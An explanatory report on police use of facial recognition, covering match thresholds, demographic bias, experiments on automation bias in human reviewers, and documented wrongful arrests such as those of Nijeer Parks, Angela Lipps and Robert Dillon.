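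A higher threshold reduces false matches for every group, but police don't always want one. Wilding and Boffey reported that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office later said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The range of results at NIST suggests that such an algorithm is achievable. It would spread false matches more fairly across groups, but searches would still return lookalikes.

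### What a poor picture does

Bhatta and colleagues blurred or shrank custody photographs and searched for the same people in a gallery of sharp pictures. The right person was always in the gallery. At the heaviest blur, one of their systems ranked a wrong person first in more than 1 per cent of searches for women. When they shrank the images to 28 pixels square, it did so in more than 10 per cent of those searches.

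The poor images lowered the right person's score but barely changed the scores of the wrong people, so in some searches a stranger outscored the right person. A reviewer can't tell this from the list, because the stranger appears first, just as the culprit would have.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports an experiment with synthetic faces that seems to show the opposite. False positives were most likely when the image quality looked ideal, and even the highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate. Different thresholds probably explain the discrepancy. Software that must always return a candidate can return a stranger instead of the culprit when the picture is bad, whereas software that can return nobody often produces an empty list. An empty list may let a culprit go, but it doesn't get anyone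 arrested.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise mainly because two faces are alike, and they occur even with pristine images. A department could therefore reject every blurred still and still get false matches.

### From the laboratory to the street

IDEMIA Public Security says NIST's benchmark evaluates performance in "real-world scenarios including mugshot identification". That description fits a border post or a custody suite, where the subject faces the camera in decent light, but not a shop's ceiling camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the benchmark's low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

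The British test has the same limitation. Its subjects were actors, extras and police cadets who had agreed to take part. Some wore sunglasses or hats, but the photographers retook blurred pictures. The National Physical Laboratory warns that forces may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

Police also search with edited photographs and pictures of lookalikes, which laboratory tests would not include. Garvie describes officers who pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, replaced the lower half of a face with one from the internet, or combined poor pictures of two different people. The software treats the borrowed features as the suspect's own, so a high score may reflect the editing more than the suspect's face. New York police have also searched with photographs of celebrities who they thought looked like the suspect.

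In the vendors' favour, NIST's tests are independent and a good way to tell strong algorithms from weak ones. NIST says that leading algorithms increasingly tolerate poor images. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* reports that, even in the worst conditions it tested, the software was much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. A department choosing between two products should probably buy the one with the better NIST results, but it can't work out its own error rate from them, because that depends on its cameras, its gallery, its threshold and how often the people it is looking for are in the gallery.

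The department could measure much of this itself. NIST advises agencies to test the working system by running large batches of searches offline, and to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. A test of police searches would need to include the reviewers as well as the software. When Garvie wrote in 2023, no study had comprehensively tested reviewers and software together as police use them.

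## What experiments show about people checking face matches

A reviewer may accept a wrong face for three reasons. He may be unable to tell the two people apart. He may be able to, but defer to the software. Or the software may show him only lookalikes, perhaps with a score or a criminal record that makes one of them seem guilty. The reason affects who deserves the blame. Psychologists have tested all three, mostly in separate experiments.

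### Automation bias in the cockpit

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aircraft. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Arresting the wrong person on a face match is a commission error, while dropping a case because the software did not return the culprit would be an omission error.

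In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid made mistakes. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

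The students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while those without it overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one of them followed none.

The aid still improved the students' overall results, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89, because it was usually right. The students underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. A vendor's warning that matches can be wrong may therefore do little on its own, because people will follow a system they already believe makes mistakes.

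In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This gives some hope that detectives will check face matches carefully, since they can review them at a desk, though their other cases may still compete for their attention.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance on simulated flights, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. If police officers respond like these pilots, a contract or policy that makes officers responsible for wrong matches won't necessarily make them check matches better.

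Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. That is encouraging for face searches, where commission errors lead to wrongful arrests. But they also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions. Clearview's 2024 rule that more than one person must review a match could fail in the same way if each reviewer relies on the other.

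### Most people are poor at comparing strangers

People recognise friends and relatives easily, even in bad photographs, and this may make them overconfident about recognising strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare people in front of them with the photographs on their identity cards. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a separate comparison, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither training nor length of service explained why.

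A year later, some of the same researchers tested how well people check the results of face search software. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), they used software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs and return the eight faces most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

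| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Anyone who had rejected every list without looking would have scored 50 per cent but never caught a fraudulent applicant. The review staff had spent an average of eight years in the job, and officers like them checked about 60 such lists a day. They had evidently learned little from this experience, perhaps because they rarely find out on the job when they are wrong.

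The time limit probably wasn't the main problem. In an earlier experiment without one, 36 students judged only 45 per cent of the lists for adult applicants correctly. The adults' two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average, which made the right face harder to recognise. But that gap in time can't explain the many mistakes on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the software, which can find much closer lookalikes in a database of a million people than a researcher can find by hand in a small one. When an earlier team assembled ten-face line-ups by hand, from photographs taken on the same day, people made errors on about 30 per cent of them.

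Participants did slightly better on applicants who were not white (52 per cent correct, against 48 per cent for white applicants), although most experiments find that people do worse on faces of another ethnicity. One possible explanation is that about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and returned closer lookalikes for white applicants.

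The specialists picked fewer wrong faces than the other groups, but they were just as likely as the others to say the applicant wasn't in the list when he was. A police force that gave its face searches to such people could expect fewer innocent suspects. But the test included only seven specialists, and they still got three lists in ten wrong.

### What happens when people know the software's answer

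In the passport experiments, participants did not see the software's result for each face. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing such a result affects people's answers. They gave volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers had assigned the labels themselves, marking each pair "same person" for half of this group and "different people" for the other half.

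To analyse the answers, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell faces apart from how readily they answer "same". The theory assumes that each pair gives a person some impression of similarity, and that he answers "same" if the impression is strong enough. His private cut-off works much like a match threshold. If H is the share of true matches that people accept and F is the share of false matches they accept, then

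sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling faces apart, and a lower c means they need less resemblance before they answer "same".

| Label | True matches accepted (H) | False matches accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
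| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed the criterion, so people needed less evidence to decide that two faces matched when the label read "same person". They could still tell the faces apart about as well as people without labels, and the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. A detective who gets a name from a colleague may therefore be just as biased as one who gets it from the software.

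People who saw no label still accepted 19 per cent of the false matches, so deference to the label accounted for only part of the errors in this experiment.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found a larger effect when most of the labels were correct, as they would be with good software. Students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed two different people. The labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest.

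In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels. The students correctly rejected 69 per cent of the mismatched pairs when the label was right and 61 per cent when it wrongly read "same". In the second, the researchers told another 30 students that some labels were wrong and that they should check each pair carefully, which is roughly what vendors tell police. These students rejected 70 per cent of the mismatched pairs when the label was right, but only 48 per cent when it wrongly read "same".

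A third group saw no wrong labels until the last third of the test, and got feedback on their answers during the first third. In that last third, a wrong label reduced their accuracy on mismatched pairs by 39 percentage points. This group's test was probably the closest of the three to working with software that is nearly always right, but the figure is rough because each student saw only one mismatched pair with a wrong label.

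People also depend more on the software when the faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. A blurred still from a shop camera might well have a similar effect, though they didn't test one.

### Deciding first and seeing the answer later

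One way to limit deference to the software is to have people decide before they see its answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recruited 129 people online and showed them 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair, participants recorded their own answer, saw a simulated system's answer, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

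Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time on their own and 78.9 per cent of the time with the system's help. They would have done better by copying all of the system's answers. Carragher and Hancock had found the same pattern in earlier experiments based on the scores of a real system. Most people failed to correct that system's errors, and they also overruled it when it was right.

When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate than they had been alone. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 138 of 774 such cases (about 18 per cent). They did so in a third of cases when they had been guessing, but in only 7 per cent when they had been sure. Recording an answer first therefore doesn't prevent deference, but it does leave evidence of it. The faces had disappeared by the time participants saw the system's answer, whereas a detective could look at them again.

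When police run a search without a threshold, a person still has to decide whether to reject every candidate, because the software cannot. The system in this experiment could answer "different", which was the correct answer for half of the pairs, so its results do not show that police should leave the decision to the software.

### What else is on the screen

Police candidate lists can be far longer than the eight faces in the passport experiments. In an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), Garvie stated that some contain a few hundred faces and that New York's system produced 200 or more. A 2018 study by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson found that longer lists make people less accurate (cited in Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*).

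The order of the list matters too, at least for fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues, who shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka ran two tests on 149 people recruited online. In each test, participants compared a real surveillance picture with three lookalikes the researchers had found on the internet, so any identification was a mistake.

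The first test randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates. On average, participants rated the man with the highest score most similar to the culprit, at 4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the man with the lowest. But the scores had almost no effect on whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose someone, about a third chose each candidate.

The second test replaced the scores with personal details, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time 84 people chose someone, and 51 per cent of them chose the man with the convictions. If the details had made no difference, about 33 per cent would have chosen him.

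Criminal records may therefore be more dangerous than scores, but this experiment isn't enough to establish that. The men in the first test were all white, those in the second were all Black, and most participants were white, so race could explain some of the difference. Most participants also did badly on questions about what they had just seen, which suggests they weren't paying close attention.

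The experiment that best imitates real police software is in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026). It copied the interface of the Italian police system, which searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50, and could call up a side-by-side comparison with any candidate. Half of the lists did not contain the face.

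The similarity percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy, which agrees with Stewart and Kukucka's result for scores. Layout had more effect. When the right face was missing, people who saw a grid of candidates wrongly picked someone from 28 per cent of the lists, compared with about 40 per cent for those who saw them one at a time or in columns of four. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, based on eyewitness research, so the evidence on layout conflicts.

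People who made more side-by-side comparisons were slightly less accurate. They may have made more comparisons because they were less sure of the answer, and the comparisons themselves probably didn't cause the mistakes. A log showing that a reviewer opened many comparisons would still not prove that the reviewer checked the match well.

### When wrong matches are rare

People get worse at finding something when they seldom see it. White and colleagues cite a finding by Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger that people checking photo identification missed more impostors when only 10 per cent of the cards belonged to someone else. A police reviewer may have the same problem if the top candidate is usually right. Better software would then produce fewer wrong matches but make people less likely to notice each one that remained.

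Software can also help with rare mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which one pair in ten was a mismatch and the system always gave the right answer. People did better with the system's help but still made mistakes. When the system answered only "same" or "different", they also became more inclined to answer "same", which did no harm in this experiment because the system was never wrong.

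According to one estimate that White and colleagues mention, only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so passport staff nearly always see lists of faces with no match in them and may miss the rare match. In White and colleagues' experiment, half the lists contained a match. The error rates of any reviewer, in a passport office or a police station, depend partly on how often the right person is on the list.

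### When people do much better

Some people are far better than average at checking face matches. Individual passport officers in White and colleagues' test scored from 20 to 85 per cent. According to Howard and colleagues, the most able people, known as super-recognisers, are better at telling faces apart and more cautious about declaring a match when the faces are difficult, both of which reduce false matches.

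In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who were already good at comparing faces on their own also tended to do best with a simulated system. Police forces can test for this ability. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes tests that include lists of eight faces like those in the passport experiment.

Choosing people who are good at matching faces may work better than training existing staff. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent, though White and colleagues cite studies in which people improved after learning which of their answers were wrong. Facial examiners get more training than other staff, but no one knows how much of their advantage at matching faces comes from it, because they also work alongside other specialists and the less able ones may leave.

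Even skilled people can be biased. In a 2006 study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

The strongest evidence for combining people with software comes from a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, which compared examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms. The examiners had months to decide and did so without seeing the algorithm's answer. Combining the two judgments, for example by averaging their ratings, can give a more accurate result than either alone.

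As with two reviewers, the improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they are equally good and r is the correlation between their errors, averaging their ratings gives

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

Suppose two judges each have a d′ of 1.39, like Howard's volunteers without labels, and are equally likely to accept a false match and reject a true one. Each will be wrong about 24 per cent of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), decisions based on the average of their ratings will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If r = 0.5, those decisions will be wrong about 21 per cent of the time.

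Two people can benefit in the same way. Howard and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs matched faces more accurately than individuals, though the improvement was smaller than if the two people's errors had been independent. This is more encouraging than the result for two-person flight crews.

An ordinary police search meets few of the conditions for these gains. The detective has usually seen the software's ranking before he compares the faces, and he may also know about a candidate's record. The software has also already chosen the candidates for their high scores, so averaging in those scores would do much less to separate the right face from the wrong ones than it does with randomly chosen pairs.

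Most people who use face recognition aren't specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 GAO finding that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training in it. Even a department with a trained examiner may benefit less than the experiments suggest, because examiners outperform other people most when they have good pictures and plenty of time. Detectives often have enough time, but they seldom get a good picture from a shop's ceiling camera.

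### How far the results apply to police work

The share of wrong faces that people accepted varied widely between experiments.

| Experiment | What people judged | Wrong faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, 2014 | A person standing in front of them and an ID photograph | 14% |
| Howard and colleagues | Pairs with no label | 19% |
| Howard and colleagues | Pairs with the label "same person" | 25% |
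| Fysh and Bindemann | Pairs wrongly labelled "same", with instructions to ignore the labels | 39% |
| Fysh and Bindemann | Pairs wrongly labelled "same", with instructions to check carefully | 52% |
| Naser and colleagues | Lists of 50 without the right face | 28–41% |
| Stewart and Kukucka | Lists of three without the right face | 57% and 74% |

The figures for lists are the chance that someone picks any of the faces, so they aren't directly comparable with those for pairs. Still, they give a rough idea of what a visual check might achieve. In the earlier example, the force's software returns 450 right faces and 165 wrong ones. Reviewers who performed as Howard's volunteers did when shown the label "same person" would accept 324 of the right faces and 41 of the wrong ones, so 11 per cent of the accepted matches would be wrong. Reviewers who performed as Fysh and Bindemann's students did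 when told to check would accept about 383 right faces and 86 wrong ones, so 18 per cent would be wrong.

So even an untrained person's check is useful. In this example, it would remove between about half and three-quarters of the wrong faces, but it would still leave dozens of innocent people under suspicion. The more cautious group would also reject more than a quarter of the correct matches.

Police reviewers might do better than this. Most of the participants were students or people earning a few dollars online, and they had no reason to fear making a mistake. Some had only seconds to look. A detective can enlarge the pictures, come back the next day or ask a specialist. Detectives can also treat a possible match as a reason to investigate further rather than as a final answer. Stewart and Kukucka mention some evidence that professional examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring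 a match.

There are also reasons to expect police to do worse. Many of the experiments used clear, front-facing photographs, and passport photographs have to meet strict quality standards. Police galleries are often larger than the collections the researchers searched, and contain closer lookalikes. Detectives also want to solve the case, unlike students, who have no stake in whether the culprit is on the list. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

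Participants in these experiments could not phone a candidate's employer or find out where he had been on the day of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka's second test came closest, because they told participants that one of the three men had been in prison at the time. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 22 picked him. The researchers suspect that some of those 22 noticed the prison record but not the dates.

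## Wrongful arrests after a face match

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a detective can check a face match against other evidence, for example by phoning the suspect's employer or asking for his bank records. In the known wrongful arrests in the United States, detectives mostly skipped such checks or ignored what they found. Several of their departments already had a written rule that a match is only an investigative lead. Much of the detail about these cases comes from the people arrested and their lawyers, often at the ACLU, and courts have not tested all of it.

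### When a glance counts as confirmation

In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, were looking for a shoplifter who had left a fake Tennessee driving licence behind. An officer photographed the licence with his phone and emailed the picture to investigators in Rockland County, New York, according to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU's New Jersey branch. One investigator cropped the picture, altered it "a little to get the pixels clear" and ran a face search, which returned a single candidate, Nijeer Parks. The Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" within half an hour.

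The shoplifter had also left a receipt, a shoe, fingerprints on a glass door and a water bottle with his DNA on it. The detective applied for a warrant anyway, telling the judge that he had received a "high profile comparison", a phrase with no fixed meaning, and that the two photographs showed the same person. Parks had been miles away at the time of the crime. When he went to the police station to clear his name, police arrested him, and he spent ten days in jail.

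Accounts differ on how much the police knew when they arrested Parks. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the DNA and fingerprints already clearly pointed to someone else, while Yu and Wessler of the ACLU write that the police didn't wait for the results. Either way, the police had much better evidence than the photograph and didn't use it.

In a similar case in Fargo, North Dakota, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from area banks in April and May 2025. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Some news reports said the probe image came from surveillance footage, but according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps's legal complaint says it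 was the photograph on the fake card. This matters because the face on a fake card may not belong to the person carrying it, in which case even a perfect match would identify the wrong woman.

Fargo detective Lucas Heck compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures. He concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the culprit, and nobody from his department contacted her before US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people*. Her complaint says her build, face and tattoos did not match those of the woman on the video. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that the complaint also says West Fargo police thought the search result was not enough to support charges.

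Lipps was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch* puts her time in jail at five months, while Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, puts it at six. The dates give 163 days, 108 of them in Tennessee. The face match may not explain all of that time because, according to her complaint, Tennessee was also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. In North Dakota, she stayed in jail because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

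Jennifer Coulson, an examiner for the state of Michigan, was trained in comparing faces, whereas Heck and the Woodbridge detective may have had little training. She chose Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates as the man who had stolen watches from an expensive shop. In 2023 testimony quoted by The Washington Post, she said she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and praised the thickness of his lips and cheeks. She had compared the faces feature by feature, as OSAC recommends, and still got the wrong man. She listed only similarities, and a lookalike will always have plenty of those, so an examiner has to look for differences to rule one out.

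### Why a line-up can repeat the error

Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others, and a witness chose him. They then got a warrant based only on the face match and the witness's choice, according to Wessler (2024) in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020, and the case against him was later dismissed.

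Three years later, the same department made the same mistake with Porcha Woodruff. Six officers arrested her for a carjacking after a witness picked her from a line-up that included her because of a face match. She was eight months pregnant, and her children saw the arrest. A prosecutor dismissed the case a month later. Detroit's police chief then acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can "taint the photo lineup by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect".

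Police add to the problem by choosing the other five photographs, called fillers, to look like the candidate, whom the software picked for looking like the culprit. The fillers therefore tend to resemble the culprit less than the candidate does, and a witness who remembers the culprit well has good reason to choose the candidate, even if he is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post, "Of course they're going to pick him."

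A witness's choice is useful evidence only if witnesses pick guilty suspects more often than innocent ones:

strength of the evidence = P(witness picks the suspect, if guilty) / P(witness picks the suspect, if innocent)

If the answer is 1, police learn nothing from the choice. Suppose the police force in the earlier example puts the 450 people it matched correctly and the 165 it matched wrongly in line-ups, and witnesses pick the suspect 60 per cent of the time when he is guilty.

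| Innocent suspects picked | Strength of the evidence | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.5 | 270 | 13 | 5% |
| 20% | 3 | 270 | 33 | 11% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 270 | 66 | 20% |

The first two rows use the rates at which students in Argueta and colleagues' experiment picked lookalikes from the smallest and largest galleries. The 40 per cent figure is a guess for a police gallery of millions. If it is about right, the line-up reduces the share of innocent suspects only from 27 per cent to 20 per cent. A detective who thinks of the witness as independent confirmation will expect a result closer to the first row.

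In Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that the witness's choice from a line-up "merely repeats" the face match rather than corroborating it. This is slightly too strong, since a witness may remember something the camera missed or say that the culprit isn't in the line-up. But it's close to the truth when the gallery is very large and the line-up shows only faces.

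Police can also push a witness who hesitates. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. A detective eventually ran a face search on a blurry still of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The search returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told officers he remembered very little.

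The Washington Post reported that body-camera footage shows Feldman at first put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. He then said he wasn't sure. An officer suggested he picture both men in a stocking cap, and when Feldman chose Gatlin, the officer said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. The police had no other evidence.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge watched the video and immediately ruled out the identification. When asked in court, the lead detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

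### What the judge doesn't hear

A judge reviewing a warrant application could catch some of these errors, but only if given the right information. Dillon's complaint describes, almost day by day, how much of the case file allegedly never reached the judge.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to get a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures from the footage to nearby agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him the result of a face search, "a 93% match" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the email didn't include the number of other candidates the search had returned or their scores.

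O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon told him he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon, and left the call out of his file.

In January, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy working during the incident. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But she had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. Two days after the line-up, an analyst searched plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles at O'Connell's request and found no trace of either in the county around the date of the crime. This is only weak evidence of innocence, because a car can easily miss the cameras.

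The man also appeared to have ordered his food online, so McDonald's may well have had his name or payment details. The complaint says the police never asked for them and nobody showed the girl any photographs. The investigation then stopped for six months.

On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the 93 per cent score and the manager's choice. It left out Dillon's denial, his scar, where he lived, the plate search, the poor quality of the picture and the fact that the manager knew the man as a regular. The deputy from another county who came to arrest Dillon told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

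According to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025), the police say that two witnesses picked Dillon, whereas the complaint describes only one. A second witness would strengthen the case against him a little, but would have had the same reason as the first to choose a lookalike.

The sheriff's office that supplied Dillon's name also arrested Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina, in the newest case on the complaint's list. The arrest followed a face search in a car theft investigation and another photo line-up. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all the charges in May 2026.

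The judge in Dillon's case knew about the face search, but in Kimberlee Williams's case even some of the detectives may not have known much about it. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. According to Yu and Wessler, the bank investigator told police in the first of three Maryland counties that the name came from "facial recognition software", but told police in the other two only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. That wording made a guess by software sound like an identification by a person. Yu and Wessler say the police then concealed the search from the court.

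Police often worded their reports to obscure the use of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, which summarises earlier reporting by the Post. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". Dillon's warrant shows that telling the judge about the search isn't enough. The judge also needs to know what the score means and what the detective found that didn't fit the match.

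### The Washington Post's review

The Washington Post investigated whether police departments usually corroborate face matches before making arrests. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against the department's own policy. An uncorroborated result was described in one police report as a "100% match".

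Florence, Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio is now suing a detective, was one of the 15. Its police had made four such arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its review in January 2025. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods".

The review counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that skipped corroboration once in a hundred cases counts the same as one that always skipped it. The 23 departments are also not a random sample, because the review could only include those that kept detailed records and agreed to share them. They may be more careful than most, or they may just use the software more.

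An arrest without corroboration can still be of the right person. In the earlier example, untrained reviewers were right about more than four in five of the matches they accepted. This may help to explain why officers keep making arrests without corroboration. A detective who relies on a match and a quick visual check will be right most of the time, and each correct arrest will make the next match seem more trustworthy.

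Police can also arrest the wrong person after a correct match. In July 2024, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a face search correctly identified him as the man in a bank's surveillance video. But he had gone there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He spent three days in jail. Checking the time stamp on the transaction would have caught the mistake, which no comparison of faces could have done.

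### How many people police have wrongly arrested

The ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests as of April 2024 and 14 as of April 2026. In July, Dillon's lawyers added Richardson's case, bringing the total to 15. Other totals differ, partly because people define a wrongful arrest differently. The ACLU's list leaves out Vernau, whom the software identified correctly, as well as Vizcay Osorio and Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., who has sued over his arrest by Houston police.

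By date of arrest, the ACLU's 14 cases are spread fairly evenly, with between one and three in every year from 2019 to 2025, so the doubling in two years doesn't mean that police are making these mistakes twice as often. Police arrested Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams in 2021, for example, but their cases became public only in 2025 and 2026. More arrests from recent years will probably come to light.

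Nobody knows how many searches police run or how many false matches detectives reject, so these cases can't be turned into an error rate. Most departments don't have to report that they use face recognition, and The Washington Post found only seven states with laws that explicitly require police and prosecutors to disclose it. Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. If each runs many searches, 15 known mistakes in seven years is a very small number, but the true number could be far larger.

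The known cases probably also make false matches look easier to disprove than they are, because they are the ones in which somebody managed to prove the police wrong. At least five of the 15 people lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime, which makes for a good alibi. Someone who lives nearby and spent the evening at home would find it much harder to prove where they were. Gatlin thought he had been with his family on the day of the attack, but he couldn't prove it because police didn't come to him until eight months later. It took him more than two years to clear his name.

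### Bad rules or bad officers?

Wessler argues that the standard warning "simply does not work". Detroit's policy, adopted in September 2019, stated in capital letters that a match was not a positive identification and told officers to investigate further. Police there arrested Robert Williams four months later and Woodruff in 2023. A Louisiana police agency agreed in its contract with Clearview that officers must do more research to verify identities. Its officers then got a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based on a Clearview result alone. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

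Wessler adds that officers who heed the warning can make things worse, because they often choose a line-up as the extra step. He concludes that the best answer is to ban police from using the technology, as more than 20 jurisdictions have done.

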